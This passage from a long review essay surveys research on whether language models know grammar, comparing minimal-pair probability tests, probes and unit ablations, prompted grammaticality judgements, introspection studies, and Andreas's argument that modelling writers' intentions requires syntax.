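| Across an object relative clause | 99 | 89 | 95 |
| BLiMP agreement | 91 | 75 | 82 |

The original verbs made the model look more consistent than it was, since scores fell by up to 40% on verbs that were very unlikely in context. But some of the apparent errors in the first two rows may not be errors. After *The officer*, "experience" could be a noun, as in *The officer experience is overwhelming*. This is another case of a different message affecting the comparison.

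Hand-picked verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. In *The senators that the skater ___ are young*, one version of BERT gave "like" a higher probability than "likes", which counted as an error. But its most probable verbs, such as "meets", "encounters" and "sees", all had the correct form.

The score that counts rare verbs as much as common ones is better suited to testing whether a model has a general rule. The weighted score is more relevant to whether the model writes correct sentences, and it improves when the program ignores improbable words. For sentences with object relative clauses, BERT put 91% of the relevant probability on correct forms. Restricting the choice to the top 60% of its distribution raised this to 97%.

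### The text before the sentence

Most tests present each sentence by itself, but a model in use almost always has other text in its context. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this matters by putting other sentences in front of minimal pairs. Randomly chosen text had little effect. When the added sentences had the same construction as the pair, grammatical ones improved the models' accuracy and ungrammatical ones lowered it.

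The theory of messages and errors suggests a reason. Several agreement errors in a row are evidence that the writer often makes them, so a good predictor of text should predict more. If $\varepsilon/K$ rises from 1/1,000 to 1/10, the correct form falls from 1,000 times as probable as the error to 10 times. If the writer has made the error nearly every time, the model should predict it again, just as a person imitating that writer would.

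A model that scores lower after ungrammatical text may therefore still know the rule. But this means that a test score applies to the context in which it was measured. A model that scores 95% on isolated sentences may do worse when it continues a badly written email.

### Simple models that also score well

A model based only on short word sequences can pass some minimal pairs. Futrell and Mahowald cite *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, by Vázquez Martínez and colleagues, for the finding that such a model does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, though not as well as a neural model. BLiMP does not control for how common its word sequences are. In *These casseroles disgust / \*disgusts Kayla*, for example, the subject is right next to the verb, so a model only needs to have learned that plural nouns seldom come before verbs like "disgusts".

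The theory of Hu and colleagues does not prevent this problem, because a model based on short sequences also approximates the probability of text. The best response is to give the simple model the same test. If it passes, the test provides only weak evidence that a larger model knows syntax, even if the larger model scores well. Marvin and Linzen ran this check in 2018, and their simple model performed mostly at chance, much like the five-word model in the 2020 SyntaxGym experiment.

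Researchers can also put more words between the subject and the verb. This rules out models that use only the last few words, but a model could still rely on the first noun, as the LSTMs of Kuncoro and colleagues partly did.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also tested models on pairs of example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook. Hu and colleagues object that these pairs are too loosely matched and so risk underestimating the models. Their own set of examples from a linguistics journal included \**The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence* paired with a long sentence about apples that fell to a lower deck. A model's preference between those two shows almost nothing about its knowledge of grammar. Pairs that are too easy have the opposite effect and make models look better than they are.

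### Signs of grammaticality inside a model

Ziv and colleagues accept that research on the inner workings of models might eventually find a notion of correctness in them. Two studies from 2026 looked for one using a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* trained a probe to tell 50,000 sentences, taken from books and a linguistic corpus, from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. Without any training on grammar tests, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical unpaired sentences in BLiMP, SyntaxGym and a third English test better than the model's own probabilities did. It was worse than probability at separating plausible from implausible sentences, so it had not simply learned to detect anything odd. The English probe also worked to some extent in other languages.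 With a Gemma 2 model of 9 billion parameters, it raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.83 on Swedish sentences and from 0.47 to 0.65 on Russian ones.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the vectors of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The probe classifies a new sentence by how far its vector points in the resulting direction. A probe made from linguists' example sentences worked on 94% of BLiMP's 67 contrasts in the best model, but only 13% in the smallest.

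They also tested whether the probe was detecting probability rather than grammaticality. They trained new probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that any probe relying on probability would learn to classify improbable sentences as grammatical. Accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 percentage points in any model. This is good evidence against Katzir's claim that the distinction is foreign to language models, at least for the larger ones.

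Some of the probes also responded to differences in plausibility and similar properties, so the signal is not purely grammatical. Comparing probabilities within pairs was still generally more accurate than using a probe to classify single sentences. A probe also shows only that the information is present in the model. Researchers train the probe separately, so the model itself may not use that information.

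### Removing units and swapping values

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and checking whether the model's predictions change. Lakretz and colleagues did this with the plural cell of an LSTM, and Yao and colleagues did it with a few neurons and an attention head in Pythia, but both groups studied only agreement.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues studied all 67 of BLiMP's contrasts in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit in their study is one number in the vector that a layer passes on. GPT-2-XL, for instance, has 48 layers with 1,600 units each, or 76,800 in total.

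For each contrast, the researchers ran 500 sentence pairs through the model and selected the 1% of units (768 in GPT-2-XL) whose activity differed most clearly between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set these units to zero and tested the model on the other 500 pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 when they removed the same number of randomly chosen units.

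The drop in accuracy varied widely between models. It was 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but only 0.8 in DeepSeek. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is 3.9 points. In most of the models, the selected units evidently contribute to the right answers, but much of the ability must lie elsewhere. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that picking the top 1% of units may miss more widely distributed knowledge.

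The researchers checked whether different contrasts depend on the same units, which a behavioural score cannot show. A model could score 90% on several kinds of agreement by using one shared mechanism or by learning a separate trick for each. When the researchers selected units for one contrast twice, using each half of the sentences separately, 63% to 95% of the units were the same, while random selection would give 1%. The overlap was 15% to 23% between different kinds of agreement, such as *these dogs* and *the dogs bark*, and only 6% to 8% between agreement and other constructions.

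These models therefore seem to treat agreement as a partly unified category, but they have no general grammar unit, since no unit was selected for all 67 contrasts. The overlap is only suggestive, because the researchers did not test how much the shared units in particular matter for agreement. When they changed a noun or verb to alter only a sentence's meaning, the units that responded still overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, so the shared units may not be exclusively syntactic.

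Removing units can also damage a model in ways unrelated to grammar. A more precise method is to replace one value with another and check that the prediction changes accordingly. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, did this in 15 languages and four models. For agreement, they used pairs such as *The man near the cabinet* and *The men near the cabinet*. They searched for a single direction $a$ in the model's vectors that carries the difference. If $b$ is the vector from the first sentence and $c$ is the vector from the second, the intervention replaces $b$ with

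$$b + (c \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

This replaces $b$'s value along the direction $a$ with $c$'s and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If the model then shifts from "is" towards "are", the direction carries information that the model uses to choose the verb.

The researchers then used the direction they had found in one language to intervene in another. This intervention worked significantly better than in control tests, where they applied it to a different construction or paired the sentences with unrelated words. They found the same for the gender of pronouns and for filler–gap dependencies. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax.

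A table of common English word sequences could not produce this result, because a direction learned from English sentences would have no effect on the verb in a Bulgarian one. The test sentences were close translations of each other, so the direction might have encoded links between translated words instead of grammatical number. But for agreement and filler–gap dependencies, the interventions also worked when new words replaced the original answers, which makes that explanation less likely.

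## Asking models to judge sentences

The simplest way to test a model's grammar is to ask it whether a sentence is correct. In 2023, several OpenAI models seemed barely to know English grammar when tested this way, although they did well when researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. Larger and newer models answer much better, but their answers are still a poor guide to the probabilities they assign.

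### Using a rule, judging a sentence and explaining the rule

A speaker of English uses the agreement rule by writing *the keys are*, judges a sentence by rejecting \**the keys is*, and explains the rule by saying that the verb agrees with the subject. Most people do the first two easily but are much worse at explaining the rule.

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to sentences tests something close to how it uses language. Asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical tests its judgement, but it must also interpret the word "grammatical" correctly and answer in the right format. To explain its answer, it must use the vocabulary of linguistics as well.

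Researchers ask models for judgements in several ways. In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) tested ChatGPT on 148 constructions by having it rate sentences against a reference sentence, rate them on a seven-point scale, and choose the more grammatical sentence of a pair. Other studies ask for a yes or no.

Asking is often the only option with commercial models, because developers rarely provide the probabilities that tests like SyntaxGym need. In 2023, OpenAI stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one GPT-3.5 model, two days before a conference accepted *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023). Asking also requires no programming, and it suits questions that are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities, such as which of two sentences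 is more plausible but less well formed.

### The bias towards "yes"

The best-known negative result comes from Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They wrote 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, covering eight phenomena, including agreement with an attractor, negative polarity items, centre embedding and adjective order. They asked three models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence.

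The models were right 57.2% of the time, and 74.7% of their answers were "yes". Because half the sentences were grammatical, these two kinds of figure are enough to work out how each model did on each half. If $a$ is a model's accuracy and $y$ is its share of "yes" answers, it was right on $a + y - 0.5$ of the grammatical sentences and $a - y + 0.5$ of the ungrammatical ones:

| Model | Date of test | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Grammatical sentences | Ungrammatical sentences |
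|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | November 2022 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | January 2023 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | February 2023 | 75% | 57.0% | 82% | 32% |

Davinci-003 answered "yes" to 95% of the grammatical sentences, but a program that ignored the sentence and answered "yes" 95% of the time would do just as well on them. The models as a group did respond to grammar a little, answering "yes" to about 82% of the grammatical sentences and 68% of the ungrammatical ones.

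The answers were also unstable. Dentella and colleagues estimated that a model's answer differed from its previous answer to the same sentence about 22% of the time, and they took this as a sign that the models were not applying rules. This is weaker evidence than the low accuracy, because the models ran at their default settings, which pick answers partly at random. A model that gave "yes" a fixed probability of 7/8 would change its answer in 2 × 7/8 × 1/8, or 22%, of trials. Counting only each model's more frequent answer to a sentence did not solve the accuracy problem, and it raised the share of "yes" answers to 85%.

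Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences, ten for each phenomenon. They were about as accurate as the models on the grammatical sentences and far more accurate on the ungrammatical ones. They also became more consistent as sentences came up again.

Dentella and colleagues expected the objection that the models had not understood the question. They replied that if critics can dismiss any test a model fails, nothing could ever count against the claim that models have human-like language abilities.

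### Prompts and probabilities in the same models

Hu and Levy tested both methods on six models: davinci-002, davinci-003, an older GPT-3 model and three sizes of Google's Flan-T5. For syntax they used 345 sentence pairs adapted from SyntaxGym and 390 from BLiMP.

They explain the difference between the methods with a familiar example. A researcher can give a model the words *The keys to the cabinet* and compare its probabilities for "is" and "are" as the next word. Or the researcher can include those words in a prompt that asks "What word is most likely to come next?" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as answers. A model that answered perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

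In one syntax test, the models judged each sentence separately, answering prompts such as "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English? *Every child has studied.*" In another, they saw both sentences of a pair and chose the better one. Seeing both raised the accuracy of every model that did better than chance, but comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences was still more accurate. Both methods compared the same two sentences in the second test, so this advantage cannot come only from having a pair to compare.

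Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt does not show that a model lacks a rule. They suggest that a model's probabilities correspond roughly to what linguists call competence (knowledge of a language), while its answers correspond to performance (the use of that knowledge in a particular task). Their prompts included no worked examples, which might have brought the models' answers and probabilities closer together.

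### The 2024 exchange

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) paired each of the same 80 sentences with one that differed only in the relevant point of grammar, and compared the probabilities davinci-002 and davinci-003 gave to each pair. Both models scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre embedding, on which people had scored only 47.1%. The less surprising a sentence was compared with its partner, the more often people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67.

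They also questioned the answer key. It marks *Gary still perhaps drives to work* as ungrammatical, but 43% of the participants accepted it. It also marks some of the pronoun sentences as ungrammatical only because they use "themselves" for one person, which is normal for some speakers.

The original study also required people to press one of two keys, while the models could reply in any form. Hu and colleagues gave four models the exact instructions that people had seen, to reply C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but davinci-002. Davinci-002 and davinci-003 were still close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than the human participants, even by the original answer key.

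In *Reply to Hu et al.* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the original researchers objected that more than half of the sentences in the new test were not in the original, and that the new test replaced judgements of single sentences with comparisons. They found that even the best surprisal threshold for separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences classified only 60% correctly for davinci-002 and 58% for davinci-003, about the same as the models' original accuracy. They also found a doubtful score in the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 data, where the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" had been counted as a correct "C".

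The threshold result is weak evidence against the models, since even a model that had learned the grammar perfectly could fail such a test. But Leivada and colleagues are right that success on pairs does not show that a model can judge a single sentence. Both sides accept that davinci-002 and davinci-003 could not do so reliably, but they disagree about what follows. The near-perfect scores on pairs make it hard to argue that these two models had learned none of the relevant rules, and the results for GPT-4 suggest that poor judgement was a weakness of particular models.

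### Whether the answers reflect the model's own probabilities

If larger models judge sentences well, researchers might hope to use their answers when they cannot get the models' probabilities. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. It used 670 sentence pairs from BLiMP and 378 from a linguistics journal, with eight wordings of the question.

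Both methods were accurate, but they often went wrong on different sentences. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two methods were unrelated. Suppose each method is right 90% of the time. They would agree on 82% of pairs even if their errors were unrelated. The value the researchers found, about 0.25, would then mean agreement on 86.5% of pairs, which is only slightly higher.

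Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, and larger ones did better when the researchers asked them to judge sentences. The accuracy results of Hu and Levy, whose open models had at most 3 billion parameters, therefore do not carry over to large models.

Song and colleagues then asked whether models can introspect, meaning that a model's answers draw on its own probabilities. Models with similar training have similar probabilities, so one model's answers will also correlate with another's probabilities, and correlation alone is not enough to show introspection. The researchers therefore tested whether the correlation was stronger when the answers and probabilities came from the same model. The most demanding comparison was with a model that differed only in its random starting point.

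Song and colleagues found no such advantage. On the 294 pairs on which models disagreed somewhat, a model's answers predicted its twin's probabilities about as well as its own, and the average correlations never exceeded 0.25. A simpler test, in which models chose the more likely next word, gave the same result. Earlier research had found signs of introspection in models trained to predict their own behaviour, but Song and colleagues point out that it had not controlled for how similar the models were. They tested only open models without such training, and accept that larger commercial models might differ.

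A large model's answer about whether a sentence is grammatical can be good evidence about the sentence but poor evidence of how the model would continue a text.

Chen and Jumelet made the same comparison in their October 2026 study of agreement in 101 languages, asking the models in English which of two sentences was correct. These are the average accuracies of the largest model they tested in each family, after training to follow instructions:

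| Model | Comparing probabilities | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| TinyAya (3.35 billion) | 74.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 3 (30 billion) | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 (35 billion) | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 76.1% | 82.3% |

When asked to judge sentences, the two smallest models appeared to have almost no competence in agreement, although their probabilities were almost as accurate as those of the other models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the gap between the two methods in the seven languages with the most web text shrank from 22.8 points at 1 billion parameters to 3.8 at 27 billion.

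Gemma 4 is the only model here that scored higher when asked to judge sentences than when scored by probability. Its base version got 84.4% when asked and 85.6% by probability. The order reversed because the probability score fell sharply after further training, not because the model's answers improved.

### Parasitic gaps and across-the-board extraction

Most of these tests use fairly simple constructions. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, tested harder ones by asking GPT-4 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 to rate sentences from 1 to 5, using 80 sets of English and Norwegian sentences.

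A **parasitic gap** is a gap that is possible only because the sentence contains another one. *Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?* has a gap after "to" and another after "in", and "which organization" fills both. The second gap is in a "because" clause, which normally blocks the link to a filler. If "it" takes the place of the first gap, the second becomes impossible: \**Which organization did you donate money to it because you believed in?*

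**Across-the-board extraction** links one filler to a gap in each of two joined clauses, as in *Which book did John read and Mary review?* Both clauses must have a gap, so \**Which book did John read it and Mary review?* is ungrammatical.

Johnsen reports that GPT-4 matched the expected ratings on 100% of the English items with parasitic gaps and 83% of those with across-the-board extraction, but on only 29% of the Norwegian items with across-the-board extraction. The perfect score is hard to interpret because the paper first lists sentences in which "it" fills only the second gap as ungrammatical, then later describes them as generally well formed, as most speakers would. GPT-4's low ratings for sentences with the first gap filled are clearer evidence that it distinguishes the two gaps.

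The paper also reports a perfect score on English yes/no questions, which test whether a model knows that the auxiliary verb at the front must come from the main clause. But its example of an ungrammatical question is \**Had the boy who is crying will go outside?*, in which "had" comes from neither clause. A model could reject this sentence just because "had" and "will" do not fit together. \**Is the boy who crying will go outside?* would be a better test.

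Researchers who use probabilities disagree about whether language models learn the same two gap constructions. Lan, Chemla and Katzir argued in 2024 that the models fail to learn them. In a January 2026 lecture, *What can language models tell us about language?*, Futrell replies that the results are not obvious failures and would count as evidence of learning if they were human reading times. The models in that dispute are much smaller than GPT-4, so GPT-4's ratings cannot settle the dispute.

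### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This might help with sentences that need careful analysis, but there is little evidence so far. Chen and Jumelet switched this feature off to keep their models comparable.

In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (*Biolinguistics*, 2025), Murphy, Leivada and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort, though they describe their subject as o3, a larger model. In one test, o3-mini correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones. This bias toward rejecting sentences is the opposite of the one that Dentella, Günther and Leivada, all co-authors of the 2025 paper, found in 2023.

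The three supposed mistakes are debatable. As the paper argues, *Jimmy expected himself to win Saul* is grammatical if Saul is a prize such as a pet or a painting, but few readers would think of that. *John likes Mary's picture of himself* is a standard textbook example of an ungrammatical sentence, although many speakers accept it.

O3-mini accepted some ungrammatical sentences elsewhere, such as *The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John*, which lacks a verb. People are also unreliable on such sentences, judging by their score of 47.1% on centre embedding in the 2023 data. O3-mini also placed only one of ten borderline sentences in the "partially acceptable" category. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are small and that they have no human scores for comparison, so the study is more useful for identifying possible weaknesses than for measuring how common they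 are.

A test from February 2026 adds little. In *Clause-Internal or Clause-External?*, Karakaş (2026) gave o1-mini, an earlier reasoning model, 100 Turkish sentences like "Ali saw that Fatma watched self", in which "self" can refer to either person. o1-mini's choices split about evenly, while a model adapted to Turkish chose the nearer person about 70% of the time. Both readings are grammatical, so an even split is not an error. The possible answers were "Ali watched" and "Fatma watched", but Fatma does the watching whoever "self" refers to, so the choice does not show how a model interpreted "self".

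### Drawing trees and explaining rules

Reasoning seems to help much more with explicit analysis. Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes updated *Large linguistic models* (2023) in 2025 to compare GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024. They wrote 120 new problems so that no model could have memorised the answers. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the results.

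One test sentence was *Eliza wanted her cast out*. It can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed, with "her cast" as a unit, or that she wanted a woman expelled, with "cast out" as a unit. All four models correctly answered that the sentence was ambiguous, but this shows very little, because every sentence in that part of the test was ambiguous and a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks. The models also had to draw a tree for each reading, and only o1's two trees captured the difference. GPT-3.5 labelled "her cast" or "her cast out" as a noun phrase in both of its trees, and GPT-4's trees were too muddled to interpret.

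O1 did far better than the other models on the tree-drawing tasks overall. Beguš and colleagues suggest that its step-by-step reasoning is the cause, but they could not test this because OpenAI does not disclose enough about how the models differ.

Murphy and colleagues dispute that such models understand grammar in this explicit sense. O3-mini drew faulty syntax trees for centre-embedded sentences. When they asked it for an ungrammatical sentence, it sometimes wrote a grammatical one and gave a mistaken reason for calling it ungrammatical. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both sets of observations can be correct.

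Models' knowledge about grammar is also patchier than their skill in using it. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) turned a reference work on 2,660 languages into multiple-choice questions, such as whether adjectives come before or after nouns. GPT-4o did best of the models tested, with 36.7% right, but no model beat always choosing the most common answer. Most of these languages have little text online, and the models did better on those with more.

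A good explanation of a grammatical rule would not prove that the model uses that rule. Futrell notes that models' explanations are not faithful accounts of how they reach their answers. A model could learn from linguistics textbooks how to draw syntax trees and still choose its verbs in some other way.

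## The argument that modelling intentions requires better syntax

A language model can write grammatically perfect text that no sensible person would write. Andreas gives an example from text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which continued "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" with "she always made it for me when I was a child". He attributes such errors to a failure to model the writer's communicative intention, which is what the writer means to convey or bring about. He argues that language models can still infer some intentions, and that inferring finer ones requires better syntax than a 2017 LSTM had. He makes the claim about syntax in half a sentence and reports no experiment to support it, so readers have to work out the argument themselves.

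### From a writer's beliefs to a text

Andreas starts from the belief-desire-intention model, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. A person has beliefs $B$ about the world and desires $D$ about how it should be. These lead to an intention $I$, and if the intention is to communicate, the result is an utterance $U$. For example, someone who believes that a kettle leaks and wants to spare other people the trouble will intend to put them off buying it, and so writes a bad review. Andreas describes a whole collection of texts in the same three steps, where "∼" means "drawn at random from":

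$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}} \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D) \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

The training text contains only the utterances. But inferring the intention still helps a model predict them, because the probability of the next token $x$ after a context $c$ is

$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_I P(x \mid c, I)\,P(I \mid c)$$

Here $P(I \mid c)$ is the probability of intention $I$ given the text so far, $c$, and $P(x \mid c, I)$ is the probability that a writer with that intention would continue with $x$. The same reasoning applies to beliefs. Hardly anyone thinks that rutabagas are sentient, but to continue a text arguing that they are, a model has to predict what else someone who thinks so would believe.

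Andreas claims that current models sometimes form rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and that these representations influence what the models write next. He does not claim that the models hold those beliefs themselves. A model can imitate many writers who disagree with one another, and the context determines which one it imitates.

### The toy encyclopedia

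To show how this could happen, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. One believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who lists ten propositions that he or she believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained an LSTM with 512 units on them, without labelling the articles by author.

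The LSTM learned to write like individual authors. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with the first type and 33% with the second, while 36% could only have come from the third. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the LSTM's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the LSTM's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of its output matched that type.

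An accuracy of 98% is probably about as high as possible. Suppose the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, and each proposition is one token. An author who believes everything will then pick all five propositions from the same set one time in 16, and will look like an author of another type. Authors who believe everything write a third of the articles, so even a perfect reader would misjudge one article in 48, for an accuracy of 97.9%.

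The experiment shows that predicting text can teach a model to infer something about the text's author. It does not test syntax, because the author's type depends only on which propositions appear, not on their order.

### The sentiment neuron

Andreas's main example from real text is Radford and colleagues' model of product reviews. These reviews resemble the toy encyclopedia because reviewers disagree with one another but each usually takes a consistent view. The model, an LSTM variant with 4,096 units, was trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without access to the star ratings.

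After training, the researchers used the values of the model's units to classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained the classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that it used surprisingly few units. One unit contained almost all the information about sentiment. With a suitable threshold, this unit alone classified 92.3% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together.

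As the LSTM read, the unit's value changed sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and it also changed at the ends of phrases and sentences. In a sentence about something that "got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence.

When the researchers then held the unit at 1 or −1, the model generated mostly positive or mostly negative reviews, respectively. Some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences. Radford and colleagues suggest that this is because the training text had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

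Andreas holds that the LSTM had inferred one part of the reviewer's intention, the attitude to convey, and used it in writing. Later work supports this but casts doubt on the importance of the single sentiment unit. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that a classifier did almost as well without the unit, and that 100 randomly chosen units did better than the sentiment unit, so the information must also be elsewhere in the network. The steering result still stands, because it is about what the LSTM writes.

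Transformers have something similar. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that a single direction in a model's vectors captures most of the sentiment of a text. Removing it reduced one model's above-chance accuracy on film reviews by 76%. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), disabling two to four neurons per layer greatly weakened a model's internal signal for an emotion, and disabling up to 128 had little further effect.

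### The claim about syntax

After noting grammatical errors in the LSTM-generated reviews, Andreas adds that "better modeling of syntax than exhibited here is almost certainly required" to infer finer-grained intentions.

"Here" refers to the LSTM of 2017, so he is not saying GPT-3 or any later model lacks the necessary syntax. Earlier in the paper he suggests that many poor outputs of newer models come from failing to model the writer rather than from bad syntax. The grilled cheese example fits this, because it is grammatical. He claims only that modelling intentions requires a minimum level of syntax, which does not imply that a current model would infer intentions better if its syntax improved further.

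Andreas offers no experiment to support the claim, and the faulty samples do not show that syntax was what limited the LSTM. The nearest evidence is a test in which Radford and colleagues used the LSTM to predict people's ratings of how closely two sentences are related in meaning. Its predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.86 for an earlier model trained on books. Radford and colleagues attribute the lower score to subject matter, since the test has sentences like "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" and the LSTM was trained only on product reviews. Weak syntax may have contributed, but the test cannot separate the two causes.

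### Intentions that differ only in structure

The best argument for the claim is that writers with different intentions sometimes use exactly the same words in a different arrangement. A model that cannot use the arrangement then has no way to tell the intentions apart. Here are three examples:

| What differs | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who did what to whom | *Ray helped Lu* | *Lu helped Ray* |
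| The scope of "only" | *Only Ray helped Lu* (nobody else did) | *Ray helped only Lu* (and nobody else) |
| The focus of a cleft | *It was Ray who helped Lu* (answers "Who helped Lu?") | *It was Lu who Ray helped* (answers "Who did Ray help?") |

Someone who writes *Only Ray helped Lu* may be complaining about everyone else, while *Ray helped only Lu* sounds more like an accusation of favouritism. Both sentences mean that Ray helped Lu, but the first corrects the belief that other people helped Lu too, and the second corrects the belief that Ray helped other people too.

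Suppose that half the writers on an office forum want to give Ray credit and the other half want to give it to Lu. Ray's supporters write sentences like *Ray helped Lu*, and Lu's supporters write sentences like *Lu helped Ray*. They otherwise write alike. A model that tracks only which words occur will give each type of writer a probability of 50%, whether it has read one sentence or a hundred.

Now suppose that a model correctly identifies who helped whom with probability $q$. If it reads $n$ sentences by the same writer, its errors are independent, and every reading favours Ray, Bayes' rule gives

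$$P(\text{supports Ray}) = \frac{q^n}{q^n + (1-q)^n}$$

With $q = 0.8$, one sentence gives 80%. Three sentences give 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 98.5%. The table shows other values:

| Sentences read correctly | Confidence after one sentence | Confidence after three that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 77.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 98.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.99% |

If each reading is right 80% of the time, all three agree only 52% of the time. Otherwise they split two to one, and the confidence is back at 80%. If the model always goes with the majority, it identifies the writer correctly 89.6% of the time.

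A model's syntax has to be better than chance but not perfect, because more text can make up for weaker syntax. This depends heavily on the errors being independent. If a model misreads every sentence of a certain form, perhaps because it takes the nearest noun as the subject, three sentences of that form give it no more information than one. The tests with attractors suggest that real errors cluster in this way. Extra text also cannot help if the writer reveals the intention in only one sentence.

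### Inferring an intention and expressing one

Andreas's claim is about inferring intentions, but the errors he cites are in text that the LSTM wrote. A model can infer an intention and still express it in bad grammar. For example, the reviewer's disappointment is obvious in "Scrap off everytime I use it", a fragment from the negative reviews.

Syntax matters more for expression when the message depends on word order. If a model imitating one of Ray's supporters puts the names in the right order 80% of the time, one sentence in five will give the credit to Lu. A model inferring an intention can combine evidence from several sentences, but each sentence it writes has to be right by itself.

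Errors in expression can also lead to errors in inference. Andreas points out that a language model picks up information about the supposed author from each token, including those it has just written, rather than starting with a fixed set of beliefs. If it writes *Lu helped Ray* by mistake, that sentence becomes evidence that the author supports Lu, and the rest of the text may reflect that support. This mistake would affect a model that reads syntax well more than one that reads it badly.

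### When words are enough

Recognising a reviewer's attitude requires very little syntax. On the film reviews, a classifier based on sequences of up to three words was right 91.9% of the time, nearly as often as the sentiment neuron. On Yelp reviews, a classifier that ignored word order scored 93.7%, compared with 95.2% for one that used all the LSTM's units. So it is not surprising that a model with poor grammar could infer this intention.

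Negation requires a little more syntax. Tigges and colleagues looked at 27 phrases such as "Don't doubt it" in a small GPT-2 model. In the first layer the vector for "doubt" was negative, but by the tenth it had usually become positive. This happened in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on how they calculated the sentiment direction. Still, a model could handle many such phrases by detecting a negative word just before the verb.

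Words also often reveal who did what to whom. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took subjects, verbs and objects from real sentences and showed people the verb followed by the two nouns in random order. Given "chewed", "bone" and "dog", for instance, people had to pick which one did the chewing. They were right about 89% of the time in English and 87% in Russian. The researchers conclude that grammar is necessary for telling who did what in at most 10–15% of such clauses. The experiment left out clauses with pronouns. After allowing for forms such as "I" and "them", the researchers estimated that English word order was redundant about 95% of the time.

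This seriously limits the argument, but the exceptions follow a pattern. People found it harder to choose when both nouns referred to living things, because the roles are often reversible, as with Ray and Lu. A writer's intentions often concern such cases, for example who helped, blamed or deceived whom. Grammar also lets people say unexpected things, which a reader would misinterpret from the words and world knowledge alone. The study covered only the relation between a verb and its two nouns, so it probably underestimates how much grammar matters in longer sentences.

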